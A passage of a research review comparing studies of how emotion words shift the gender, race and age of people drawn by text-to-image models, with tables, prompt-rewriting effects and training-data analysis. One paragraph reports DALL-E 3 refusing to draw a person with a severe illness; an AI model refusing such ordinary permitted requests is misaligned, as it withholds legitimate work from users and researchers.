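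The share of faces rated low in attractiveness may have increased much more under disgust because the models drew different people, or because they drew similar people with expressions that look unattractive. Age helps to separate these explanations, because the classifiers rated 18.1% of the middle-aged neutral faces as low in attractiveness but only 2.4% of the young ones. If those rates had stayed fixed and only the age mix had changed, the low-attractiveness share would have risen by about 8 percentage points under anger, more than half of the actual 14-point increase, and by between 5 and 6 points under disgust, where the actual increase was 43 points.

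Ageing thus accounts for much of the effect of anger but little of the effect of disgust. Comparisons within groups support this conclusion, as disgust raised the low-attractiveness share by 32 points among young people and by 48 points among women. A wrinkled nose and a raised lip may be enough to lower the attractiveness score of almost any face. If so, the result reflects how disgust looks more than which people the models associate with it.

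### Do valence and arousal explain the pattern?

Wei and colleagues explain the shifts mainly by valence and partly by arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is). They class happiness as positive, surprise as ambiguous, and anger, disgust, fear and sadness as negative. On this account, unpleasant words move the output towards men, White people and older people, while a pleasant word leaves it nearly unchanged. Arousal would explain why sadness, the calmest of the unpleasant emotions, has a weaker effect than the others.

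To test this, the next table gives the TVD between each emotion's pooled profile and the neutral profile, calculated from the shares above. Opposite changes in different models cancel out when pooled, so the values understate how much individual models changed.

| Emotion | Valence | Gender | Race | Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Negative | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | Negative | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
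| Surprise | Ambiguous | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Fear | Negative | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Sadness | Negative | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Happiness | Positive | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Valence correctly predicts the two ends of the table. Happiness has the smallest effect on each attribute, and two unpleasant emotions have the largest average effects. All four unpleasant emotions also shift the output towards men, White people and people over 40. This pattern explains the results for sadness and fear, which the gender stereotypes predict incorrectly.

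Valence does not explain the effects of surprise. If the valence of surprise lies between pleasant and unpleasant, its effects should lie between those of happiness and those of the unpleasant emotions. But its average effect is larger than that of fear or sadness, and its effect on race is the largest of all. The high arousal of surprise could make up for its milder valence and so explain the size of the shift, but not its direction. Like the unpleasant emotions, surprise produces more men and more White people, but it produces fewer middle-aged people, whereas the unpleasant emotions produce more.

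Anger and fear are a second difficulty for the account. Both are unpleasant and highly activated, so the account gives no reason to expect them to differ much. But "angry" produced 95.4% male-coded faces, while "fearful" produced 73.3%, almost the same as the figure for the calmer "sad". Anger's effect on age was also more than three times that of fear.

As further support, Wei and colleagues compare "sad" with "unhappy". The two words gave nearly the same gender and race profiles, but "unhappy" produced older people, especially more middle-aged and older men. The researchers infer that the models treat "unhappy" as slightly more negative than "sad". This reasoning is circular, because their evidence that "unhappy" is more negative is the same shift towards older men that the negativity is supposed to explain. Independent ratings of how unpleasant people find the two words would avoid this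 circularity. The difference also varied widely between models, from almost nothing in Qwen to a large change in age in FLUX.

People associate powerful emotions with men and powerless ones with women, and this division fits the gender results better. Among the four unpleasant emotions, which have roughly the same valence, the powerful ones (anger and disgust) produced more than 90% men, and the powerless ones (fear and sadness) produced fewer than 75%. "Sad" and "fearful" therefore match the stereotype when compared with "angry", though not when compared with the neutral baseline.

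Any unpleasant emotion may therefore shift the images towards men, with a smaller adjustment that depends on whether the emotion seems powerful. Four words are too few to establish this, since some distinction will divide almost any four words into the right pairs. The word "proud" would be a better test, because pride is pleasant but *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions* found that people associate it with men. "A proud person" should produce about as many women as "a happy person" if only pleasantness matters, and fewer if power matters too.

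## Do other studies and other systems show the same pattern?

Wei and colleagues used one prompt template, one classification program and eight models that anyone can download. Studies with other wordings, human raters and commercial systems help show whether their results depend on those choices. Most of these studies also find that unpleasant words produce more images of men, but their results on race conflict.

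### Pleasant and unpleasant emotions in two open models

In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and the newer Flux-1 to generate more than 16,000 pictures for 160 topics, including occupations, religion and emotions. The emotion prompts included "a photo of a sad person" and "a photo of a happy person". The researchers removed distorted or abstract pictures, and several people then labelled the apparent gender, race, age and body size of everyone in the rest.

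The results group all emotions as either positive or negative. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the male-coded share was 51% for positive emotions and 72% for negative ones. In Flux-1, the shares were 35% and 50%. The table also includes the same study's results for prompts about attributes, such as "successful" or "ignorant", and actions, such as studying or fighting. In the last row, the positive figure is the audit's result for "happy", and the negative figure is the average for its four unpleasant emotions. All figures are percentages.

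| Source | Prompts | Male-coded, positive | Male-coded, negative | White, positive | White, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Emotions | 51 | 72 | 60 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Attributes | 37 | 90 | 79 | 81 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Actions | 53 | 87 | 76 | 50 |
| Flux-1 | Emotions | 35 | 50 | 85 | 90 |
| Flux-1 | Attributes | 68 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Flux-1 | Actions | 53 | 68 | 75 | 80 |
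| Eight-model audit | Emotions | 58 | 83 | 43 | 75 |

Negative prompts produced more men in every row. Since people labelled the pictures, the agreement on gender does not depend on FairFace. The increase was larger for attributes than for emotions in both models. Unpleasant words apparently produce more men even when they do not name an emotion, which supports the view that the models respond to unpleasantness in general.

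The results for race conflict. Under negative emotions, the White share in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell by 15 percentage points, while the Latino share rose from 3% to 33% and the Middle Eastern share from 0% to 7%. (A table in the paper gives 0% for Latino people under positive emotions, but that row sums to only 97%, so the 3% in the text is probably right.) In the audit, all four unpleasant emotions raised the White share.

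Both studies found a drop in the share of Black people. It fell from 27% to 3% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the audit, it was 19% for "happy" and averaged 5% for the unpleasant emotions. The studies differ on who replaced them: mainly Latino people in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and White people in the audit.

Labelling errors probably don't explain this conflict, since the human raters tested by Wei and colleagues recognised White faces reliably. Confusion between Latino and Middle Eastern people wouldn't explain it either, because the two groups' combined share grew from 3% to 40%. A difference between models is a more likely explanation. Flux-1 produced slightly more White people for negative prompts in all three rows, as the audit's models did, though its White share was already too high to rise much.

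The study has no neutral baseline, so the gap between the two groups could mean that negative words add men, that positive words add women, or both. Pooling the emotions also hides differences between them. If "angry" produced almost only men and "sad" produced more women than usual, as the stereotypes predict, the average could still be 72%.

The samples for Flux-1 also appear to be small. All of its emotion percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 pictures in each group. The rise from 35% to 50% would then be a change from 7 men to 10, which could easily happen by chance. The samples for Stable Diffusion 1.5 must be larger, since 1% of the people generated under positive emotions were labelled neither male nor female, and a share that small requires at least 67 pictures. If both groups had that many, chance would be unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points.

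In the audit, the largest effect was that people in their forties and fifties replaced people in their twenties and thirties. The study can't confirm this because its label "adult" covers both groups. Its other age groups are seniors and young people up to early adolescence. The share of young people in Flux-1's pictures rose from 5% to 30% under negative emotions, whereas teenagers became rarer in the audit. However, with only 20 pictures in a group, that is a rise from one young person to six.

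Porikli and Porikli also collected 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search with the same prompts. They report that searches with negative emotion words returned more men there too, and that racial differences were much smaller than in the models' images, but they give no percentages for emotions.

### Social traits in the systems of 2022

Some of the same shifts had appeared three years before the audit's first version, in a study of words that describe character. Fraser and colleagues took 16 pairs of opposite traits from a psychological model of stereotypes that sorts traits by agency (power and status), beliefs (from conservative to progressive) and communion (warmth and honesty). In October 2022 they had each of the three systems generate 12 pictures for each trait word and 24 with no trait word.

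The communion words are the closest to the emotions in the audit, because they contrast "friendly", "likable" and "sincere" people with "unfriendly", "unpleasant" and "dishonest" ones. From surveys of North Americans, the researchers expected the unfavourable words to produce more men, younger people and darker skin. The results were as follows:

| System | Gender | Skin colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
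| Midjourney | More men | No significant difference | Older |
| DALL-E 2 | No significant difference | Lighter | Older |
| Stable Diffusion | More men | Lighter | No significant difference |

Every significant difference was in the direction that the audit later found for unpleasant emotions. The gender results matched the stereotype, but the skin colour and age results contradicted it. Human stereotypes therefore do not easily explain why the results agree with the audit. A general tendency of image generators to draw older, lighter-skinned men for unpleasant words fits the results better, although 12 pictures per word is a small sample and no system showed all three effects.

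The word "poor" was an exception. It produced mostly darker-skinned men in all three systems, and Bianchi and colleagues also found that "a poor person" produced faces with dark skin in Stable Diffusion. An unpleasant word can therefore produce fewer White people when a strong stereotype links it to another group. This could help explain why, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the White share fell for some kinds of negative prompt and stayed level for others.

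The audit's results for anger and disgust suggested that power matters as well as pleasantness, and the agency words partly test this idea. Only the Midjourney results support it. In that system, words such as "high-status" and "dominating" produced more men, and "powerless" produced more women. DALL-E 2 showed no significant difference, and in Stable Diffusion "powerful" tended to produce lighter-skinned women.

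Adding a trait word may also affect who is generated, regardless of the word's meaning. Stable Diffusion generated mostly women for "portrait of a person", but mostly men when the prompt included a trait from any of the three dimensions. The result for "happy" is evidence against a general effect in the audit, but the audit included no other pleasant word and no neutral adjective.

Bianchi and colleagues tested a few prompts that combine an emotion with a social group. "A happy couple" and "a happy family" produced couples who appeared to be a man and a woman. The researchers criticise this as a narrow picture of family life, but they did not compare these prompts with "a couple" or "a sad couple", so the result doesn't show that "happy" had any influence. Stable Diffusion may draw couples this way by default.

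Comparing "a loving family" with "a divorced family" comes closer to varying the emotion, although "divorced" describes a legal status and only suggests unhappiness. Porikli and Porikli used such prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the White share fell from 90% for positive descriptions to 29% for negative ones, while the Latino share rose to 40%. In Flux-1, the White share again rose instead, from 90% to 95%.

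### Unpleasant words in commercial systems

All eight models in the audit are open, so researchers can download and run them. Many people instead use closed systems such as Midjourney, ChatGPT and Gemini, which are available only through the companies that run them. Wei and colleagues say that leaving out these systems is one of the audit's limitations.

Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Draw an Ugly Person*, tested four closed systems with words that include at least one emotion. They chose the words by asking ChatGPT 12 times for 15 characteristics associated with ugliness and keeping the 13 most frequent, such as "bitter", "cruel", "arrogant" and "unpleasant". In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini to draw a person with each characteristic and a person with its opposite, such as "sweet" for "bitter". They then repeated the original words with an instruction to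 draw "within the context of ugliness". Each system produced four pictures per prompt, making 624 across the four systems.

"Bitter", the closest of these words to an emotion, produced 11 men, 4 women and one person whose gender the researchers could not identify. Most of the other words describe moral failings. "Arrogant", "intolerant" and "unpleasant" each produced at least 15 men in 16 pictures, while "sweet", "kind", "gentle" and "pleasant" produced mostly women.

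Race and age also shifted in the same direction as in the audit. Only 14 of the 208 people drawn for the unpleasant words looked non-White. The people drawn for the opposites were more varied, and White people were not the majority for about half of these words. The most common age group was middle-aged for seven unpleasant words, including "bitter", "cruel" and "harsh", and young adult for nearly all of the opposites.

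This is the best evidence that the audit's pattern extends to closed systems, but it is weak evidence about any one word or company. Four pictures per system are too few to compare ChatGPT with Gemini. The results for "bitter" changed to 7 men and 8 women when the prompt mentioned ugliness. The more unpleasant prompt should have produced more men if unpleasantness always added them, though a difference this small may be due to chance.

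Kwon and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to reduce bias may contribute to the pattern. Developers often adjust a model after its main training so that it avoids insulting portrayals of minorities. A system adjusted this way might draw White men for "cruel" because unfavourable portrayals of them are the least likely to bring complaints. Such over-correction would explain why the pleasant words produced more diverse people than the unpleasant ones.

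The older results suggest that over-correction is not the only cause. In 2022 OpenAI was already diversifying the people that DALL-E 2 showed, while the company behind Stable Diffusion rejected filtering prompts and pictures and left responsible use to its users. Fraser and colleagues found that both systems generated people with lighter skin for words such as "threatening". Over-correction could still have strengthened the tendency in the 2025 commercial systems.

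Some closed systems refuse unpleasant prompts. Papazova, Hasan and Khorikian-Ghazari (2025), in *Biased AI generated images of mental illness*, compared six psychiatric prompts with six similar prompts about physical illness in mid-2024. DALL-E 3 refused to draw a person suffering from a severe illness, whether mental or physical. Microsoft's Designer drew a woman surrounded by butterflies and flowers when asked for a realistic picture of electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment. Midjourney refused nothing, but its picture of an incident in a psychiatric institution resembled a horror film, while its picture of an incident in an ordinary hospital showed typical emergency care.

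The researchers did not count genders, ages or races, so their study provides little evidence about who appears in the images. It does show a difficulty for any audit of closed systems. If a system refuses some emotion prompts more often than others, the remaining images may not represent how it handles the emotion.

Two other studies of illness also bear only indirectly on emotions. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* covers 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases from four commercial generators, in which White people were over-represented compared with real patients. Respondents in *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* judged generated pictures of depression to be more stereotypical than media pictures, and thought the media pictures better represented the relationship between gender and depression.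 Depression is related to sadness, but a prompt that names an illness may produce different pictures from one that uses the word "sad".

### Neutral prompts in Gemini and GPT

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) is a larger study of newer commercial systems, using prompts that named no emotion. Balestri generated 3,200 pictures with the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He asked each model for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "an individual", "a human being" and "someone", 400 times each, and used a classification program to estimate the demographics of the people shown.

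Gemini produced 93.7% women and GPT produced 70.6% men. About 96% of the people from each model looked White. The average person looked 26.5 years old in Gemini's pictures and 31.7 in GPT's. The two models' gender defaults differ as much as those of many models in the audit.

The male-coded share also depended heavily on the wording in GPT, but not in Gemini:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, male-coded (%) | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, male-coded (%) |
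|---|---|---|
| A human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| An individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| A person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |

Changing "a human being" to "someone" lowered the male-coded share in GPT by 72 percentage points, almost twice the average effect of "angry" in the audit. A test of emotion words in this system would therefore need the same noun in the emotion prompt and the neutral prompt. The noun would also limit how large an increase the test could find, because the share can't exceed 100%. Adding "angry" could raise the share by less than one point for "a human being" and by at most 36 points for "a person."

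About 96% of the people each system generated were White, so neither could show much of the shift towards White people that the audit found. But Gemini's default for "a person" is almost entirely female, which leaves plenty of room for unpleasant emotions to add men. Balestri did not test emotion words, so his study provides only the baselines for such a test.

### Hidden changes to the prompt

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually adding details, before passing it to the image model. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. Users typically cannot turn the rewriting off, and the ordinary web interfaces do not show the rewritten text, but the researchers could retrieve it through the companies' programming interfaces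 (APIs).

Some of the rewritten prompts specify the attributes that an emotion audit measures. Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a description of a man and a woman embracing on a beach. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as a family with an East Asian mother, a White father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. The first rewrite set the couple's genders before the image was generated, and the second added a racial mix that the image model might not have produced by itself.

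The effect on an emotion test can be written as a simple formula. Suppose the image model always draws the gender that the rewritten prompt specifies. Then:

male-coded share = m + u × a

Here m is the share of rewritten prompts that specify a man, u is the share that leave gender open, and a is the male-coded share that the image model produces when a prompt leaves gender open. The remaining prompts specify a woman.

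Prompt rewriting can hide an emotion effect. In the audit, the average male-coded share was 57.6% for the neutral prompt and 95.4% for "angry". If the language model specified a man in 40% of prompts and a woman in another 40%, regardless of the emotion, those shares would become 52% and 59%. The gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 8, although the image model would still link anger with men as strongly as before.

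Rewriting prompts can also create an effect. Suppose an image model draws men 57.6% of the time, with or without the word "angry". If the language model turned 80% of the requests for an angry person into descriptions of a man and left the gender open in the rest, 92% of the pictures would show men. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that language models associate anger with men and sadness with women. A system that rewrites prompts might therefore produce more women for "sad", as the human stereotype predicts, even if its image model alone would produce more men.

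The neutral baseline can change as well. In the rewritten prompt for "a couple", both people are smiling. If a system adds smiles to prompts that mention no emotion, comparing them with "happy" prompts will show little difference.

Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts changes the final pictures. They took prompts about everyday situations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with the versions rewritten for GPT Image 1.5, and gave both sets to two open models that do no rewriting of their own. The rewritten prompts led to more stereotyped pictures, with kangaroos for Australia and pubs for the United Kingdom. Because the same models drew the pictures for both sets, the difference must come from the rewriting. The experiment covered countries rather than emotions, but the researchers note that the same method would work for other social attributes.

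Rewriting prompts can also make pictures more diverse. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had a language model modify prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The pictures became more varied without any change to the image generators, though for elaborate prompts they sometimes departed from what the user wanted. A commercial system that used this method could appear to have no link between emotion words and demographics even if its image model had a strong one.

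Some open models have a related step, in which a language model processes the prompt under built-in instructions called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) examined such models, including SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, which are also in the emotion audit. These models don't necessarily write out a new prompt, but the instructions affect the numerical version of the text that guides image generation.

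The researchers converted this numerical version back into words to see what it contained. When a prompt named only an occupation, the resulting text often included words for a gender, but did so much less often when the researchers removed the system prompt. The demographic details in the text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, so the text step explains only part of who appears in the pictures.

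Wei and colleagues ran all eight models with default settings, which probably included these instructions. SANA's strong skew toward women and Qwen's toward men may therefore come partly from how a language model processes "a person", and so may their responses to emotion words. The audit still shows what users of these models get, but it cannot separate the text step's effect from the image model's.

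The same uncertainty affects the neutral prompts in GPT Image 1.5. Balestri attributes the reversal for "someone" to associations inside the image model, but a language model that rewrote "someone" as "a young woman" would produce the same result. Reading the rewritten prompts could settle the question, if the company makes them available. xAI, which makes Grok, stopped doing so around March 2026, and its system now returns an empty field instead.

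## What happens when the prompt fixes the person and the emotion is what varies?

Researchers can also prompt for "a woman" or "a man" and record which emotion appears on the face. In a variant, the prompt names both the person and the emotion, and raters judge how strongly the face shows that emotion.

The two designs can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model generates 1,000 people, 600 of them men, and 6% of the men and 3% of the women look angry. That makes 36 angry men and 12 angry women, so 75% of the angry faces are male. Prompts that fix the person would give the 6% and the 3%, while prompts that fix the emotion would give the 75%. If only 200 of the 1,000 people were men, there would be 12 angry men and 24 angry women. Only a third of the angry faces would then be male, even though men would still look angry twice as often as women.

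Bayes' rule connects the two results through the neutral baseline. In the first case, there are 1.5 men for each woman overall and 3 among the angry faces. In the second, the ratio of men to women rises from 0.25 overall to 0.5 among the angry faces. The ratio doubles in both cases, just as 6% is double 3%. Researchers can therefore use an emotion audit that reports its baseline to predict the result of the reverse design.

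The prediction holds only if the prompt "an angry person" narrows the model's output to the angry people it would sometimes generate anyway. A model might instead generate its usual mix of people and add scowls. The demographics would then stay the same, even if the model's men look angry much more often than its women when the prompt doesn't mention emotion.

### Smiling and mood

The first audits of this kind used pictures of people at work. Sun and colleagues (2024) examined more than 15,000 pictures from DALL-E 2. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) reports that they found women smiling and tilting their heads down more often than men, especially in occupations where most workers are women. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) examined pictures from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. The women looked younger and happier, while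 the men looked older and had more neutral or angry expressions.

Leppälampi and colleagues found a similar difference in two systems from early 2024. They had DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, another commercial generator, draw people in 85 occupations, then sorted the expressions in 602 usable pictures. In DALL-E 3, 66.7% of the women and 27.6% of the men smiled. In Ideogram, the shares were 74.5% and 33.3%. Men looked focused more than twice as often as women in both systems. The figures for women in DALL-E 3 are less certain because the system drew only 39 women and 272 men. The study had no category for anger, so it cannot confirm Zhou and colleagues' finding about angry men.

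The prompts in this study named an occupation but not a gender, so the researchers judged gender from the pictures. If a model draws more women as receptionists and more men as electricians, the women in its pictures may smile more often just because it draws receptionists smiling.

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation in *Strike a POSE* by putting the gender in the prompt. For each of 20 occupations, they generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". A program that answers questions about images, instructed not to infer gender, then described each picture. In all four open models they tested, women smiled more and furrowed their brows less than men. In FLUX.1, the share of pairs in which only the woman smiled was 34.4 percentage points higher than the share in which only the man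 did. Women also smiled more in plain portraits that named no occupation.

The furrowed brows are weaker evidence of a link between men and anger. People also lower their brows when they concentrate, and the models more often showed the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera.

Posing could likewise explain why the women smile, but probably only in part. Chakraborty and colleagues developed a correction that averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman during the early steps of noise removal, so that both pictures get much the same layout. This removed most of the overall difference in posture, activity and framing, but reduced the gap in smiling by only 34% to 50%.

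The smile audits match the stereotype that women are happier, but in the audit by Wei and colleagues, the word "happy" did not change the share of people coded as male. The difference in design does not by itself explain this discrepancy. Across both systems in *The Digital Mirror*, about 73% of women and 30% of men smiled. If the same rates held among the neutral faces in Wei and colleagues' audit, about 65% of the smiling people would be women, but women made up only 42% of the people generated for "happy".

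This gap may be partly due to the studies using different prompts and mostly different models. But we would also expect it if "happy" mainly adds a smile to the person the model would have drawn anyway. Running both designs on the same models would show which explanation is right.

Fixing age in the prompt and measuring emotion has given no clear result. Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025), in *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, entered 31 prompts about older adults, such as "elderly" and "dementia", into DALL-E 2 in 2022 and again in 2023. Ten evaluators classified the expressions in 300 pictures. The numbers of positive, neutral and negative expressions did not differ significantly in either year. The paper's discussion still describes negative emotions as predominant, which its statistics do not support. The study also had no younger people for comparison,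 and some of its prompts named illnesses, so it reveals little about whether DALL-E 2 linked unhappiness with age itself.

### How strongly a face shows the requested emotion

Lawrence's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, used the other variant of the reverse design. She specified gender, race and emotion in the prompt and compared the generated faces with photographs of real people. She used the image-to-image function of Leonardo.Ai, an online service that runs versions of Stable Diffusion. This function starts from an existing photograph as well as a prompt. The photographs came from RADIATE, a research collection in which men and women of several races pose emotions.

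In the thesis's second study, 450 undergraduates rated how strongly generated faces expressed each of six emotions, on a scale from 0 to 5. The 72 faces showed Asian, Black and White men and women expressing anger, fear, happiness or sadness, with three faces for each combination. Lawrence had chosen these faces mainly because people in a pilot study often mistook them for real, and she did not tell the undergraduates that any were generated.

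Lawrence calculated three measures from these ratings. Accuracy is how often the intended emotion received the highest rating, intensity is the rating it received, and saliency is that rating's share of all the ratings for the face. The table gives the differences in accuracy and intensity between generated and real faces as Cohen's d, here the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants. Positive values mean the generated faces scored higher.

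| Group | Anger, accuracy | Anger, intensity | Sadness, accuracy | Sadness, intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Asian women | −0.52 | −0.88 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| White women | −0.37 | −0.09 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Black men | −0.39 | −0.74 | 1.45 | 0.93 |
| Asian men | −0.79 | −0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| White men | −1.41 | −2.09 | 1.43 | 0.80 |

Black women were the only group whose generated faces looked angrier than the real ones, and participants also recognised their anger more accurately. Saliency showed the same pattern. Lawrence suggests that the generator learned the stereotype of the "angry Black woman" from its training data, though she did not examine that data.

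Poor image quality is unlikely to explain the result. In the thesis's first study, which used an earlier model, 138 participants could tell generated people from real ones more easily when the people were of colour than when they were White. Lower quality might make an expression weaker or harder to read, but it probably wouldn't make anger clearer for only one group.

A more serious concern is that the result depends on a few real photographs. If the Black women in them happened to pose mild anger, an ordinary angry face would look intense by comparison. The third study shows some sign of this, since its real photographs of Black women came across as the closest to neutral on two measures.

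Comparing the generated faces only with one another avoids part of this problem. Participants rated anger in the generated faces as more intense than happiness for Black women and Black men, but not for any other group. This suggests that the generator may link anger with Black people, although three faces per combination are too few to establish this.

The results for sadness contradict the usual gender stereotype. Generated men looked sadder than real men in all three racial groups, while generated women looked slightly or moderately less sad than real women. This agrees with the audit, in which "sad" produced more men. However, participants often failed to recognise sadness in the real men's photographs, and Lawrence suggests that people find sadness hard to pose. The difference between generated and real men may therefore be partly due to the real photographs.

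Happiness looked less intense in generated faces than in real ones for every group, but the drop was larger for men than for women of the same race. This fits the smile audits. Participants recognised fear significantly more accurately in generated faces than in real ones only when the faces were of White women. Lawrence speculates that the training data contain many frightened White women from horror films.

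How strongly a generator shows a group's anger does little to predict how often that group appears when the prompt says "angry". At least 58% of the angry people in the audit were White men, yet White men's anger lost the most intensity in the thesis. Black women's anger gained intensity, although very few of the audit's angry people were women of any race. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. But an audit that counts angry faces could miss a stereotype that appears only when a user asks for a Black woman.

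### First impressions of generated faces

In the third study, Lawrence asked what else people infer from these faces. Each of 81 undergraduates saw 72 happy and angry faces, half of them generated, and wrote three to ten first impressions of each. Two coders scored the answers for valence, arousal, warmth and dominance. Some participants saw labels that correctly identified the generated faces, some saw incorrect labels and some saw none. The labels made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

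Among the angry faces, generated Black women seemed colder than real ones (d = 0.50), while generated faces of every other group seemed warmer than real ones. Generated Black women also seemed more dominant than real ones (d = 0.48), while generated faces of the other groups seemed less dominant. The dominance result combines happy and angry faces, so it does not isolate the effect of anger.

Angry women made a more negative impression in generated faces than in real ones in all three racial groups. The difference was largest for White women (d = 1.40), followed by Black women (0.62) and Asian women (0.24). The third study therefore supports the stereotype on warmth and, less directly, on dominance, but not on valence (how unpleasant the women seemed).

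Participants often did not see anger in the Asian faces that were meant to look angry. Their most common word for both the men and the women was "confused", followed by "worried" for the men and "angry" for the women. For the Black women, the most common word was "angry". Lawrence connects the responses to the Asian faces with a stereotype of Asian people as passive. The audit's results fit this stereotype too, since its models rarely generated Asian people when the prompt included "angry".

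### Emotions that language models assign to men and women

The reverse design can also be used with text alone. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told five language models (three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7b and GPT-4) to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation. The 7,586 situations, such as a serious argument with a loved one, came from a survey of about 3,000 people in 37 countries. The study used three wordings of the role for each gender and collected more than 200,000 usable answers.

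The models gave "anger" almost twice as often in the role of a man as in the role of a woman. They gave "sadness" about one and a half times as often for women as for men. The differences went in the same direction in all five models but varied in size. The largest Llama 2 model gave "anger" 3,270 times for men and 645 times for women, while Mistral-7b had the smallest differences overall.

The survey had also recorded each person's gender and the emotion they had actually felt, so the researchers could check whether the models' answers reflected real differences, and they concluded that the answers did not. In one set of results, the models correctly identified 93% of the situations that had angered men but only 49% of those that had angered women. When the models predicted anger, they were right 51% of the time for men and 81% of the time for women. They therefore predicted anger too often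 for men and missed about half of the situations that had angered women.

Bayes' rule lets us compare these answers with the image audit. For each emotion, the next table shows the male share that the image models would produce if they linked emotions with gender as strongly as the language models do. Each share comes from multiplying the audit's baseline of about 1.36 men to each woman by the ratio of men's to women's answers for that emotion.

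| Emotion | Answers for men | Answers for women | Predicted male share (%) | Male-coded share in the audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 | 72 | 95.4 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 | 53 | 73.3 |
| Joy/happiness | 4,415 | 6,520 | 48 | 57.7 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 | 47 | 73.9 |

Anger shifts both language models and image models towards men, and it shifts the image models further. Sadness and fear shift the two kinds of model in opposite directions from the 57.6% baseline, and for sadness only the language models shift in the direction of the human stereotype. The difference between the designs cannot explain these opposite shifts, because the calculation already accounts for it.

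The difference between feeling an emotion and showing it does not explain the contrast either. The language models named feelings and portraits show expressions, but human stereotypes about who shows sadness would predict even more women than the language models' answers do.

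## Where could the link between emotion words and demographics come from?

Image generators learn what "angry" looks like from captioned pictures, so the training data are the first place to look for the source of the link. Most developers don't publish theirs, but LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, is public.

### Expressions in the training pictures

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million web addresses from the collection, retrieved 464,161 pictures and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's gender, age and race. Another program, Emo-AffectNet, labelled the facial expression. It is right for 66.4% of the faces in a standard test set, so about a third of its labels may be wrong.

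FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace more than 70%. To measure how strongly a group and an expression go together, the researchers used a statistic called Ducher's Z. For a positive link, such as the one between men and anger, the formula is:

Z = [P(male and angry) − P(male) × P(angry)] / [min(P(male), P(angry)) − P(male) × P(angry)]

The numerator is the share of angry men beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. Z is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they overlap as much as they can. A similar formula gives values down to −1 when a combination is rarer than chance would produce.

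Z was 0.42 for men and anger (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.43) and 0.19 for women and happiness. If 60% of the faces were male and 5% were angry, angry men would make up 3% of all faces by chance and 5% at most. A Z of 0.42 means the actual share is 42% of the way from 3% to 5%, or 3.84%, so about 77% of the angry faces would be male. The 77% doesn't depend on the assumed 5%, as long as angry faces are rarer than male ones.

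In this example, men look angry about 2.2 times as often as women. Applying that ratio to the baseline in the audit by Wei and colleagues would give 75% male-coded faces for "angry", while the models produced 95.4%. The training faces would thus explain the direction of the shift and a little under half of its size.

The next table compares the links that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues describe with the shifts in the audit.

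| Emotion | Gender link in LAION-5B | Change in male-coded share in the audit | Age link in LAION-5B | Age shift in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Men | +38 points | Fewer people under 30 | Older |
| Disgust | Men | +33 points | Fewer people under 30 | Older |
| Happiness | Women | None | None described | Slightly younger |
| Sadness | None described | +16 points | Fewer older people | Older |
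| Fear | None described | +16 points | Fewer older people | Older |
| Surprise | None described | +22 points | Fewer older people | Younger |

Anger and disgust fit this explanation well. For happiness, a Z of 0.19 would mean that women make up about half of the happy faces but only 40% of all faces, so "happy" should have produced more women, but it did not.

The described links are weakest at explaining the results for sadness and fear. They do not explain why these words produce more men, and the age links run in the opposite direction to the age shift in the generated images. The data also do not explain why every word except "happy" shifts the images towards White people. In LAION-5B, the links between expression and race were weak and often differed between FairFace and DeepFace.

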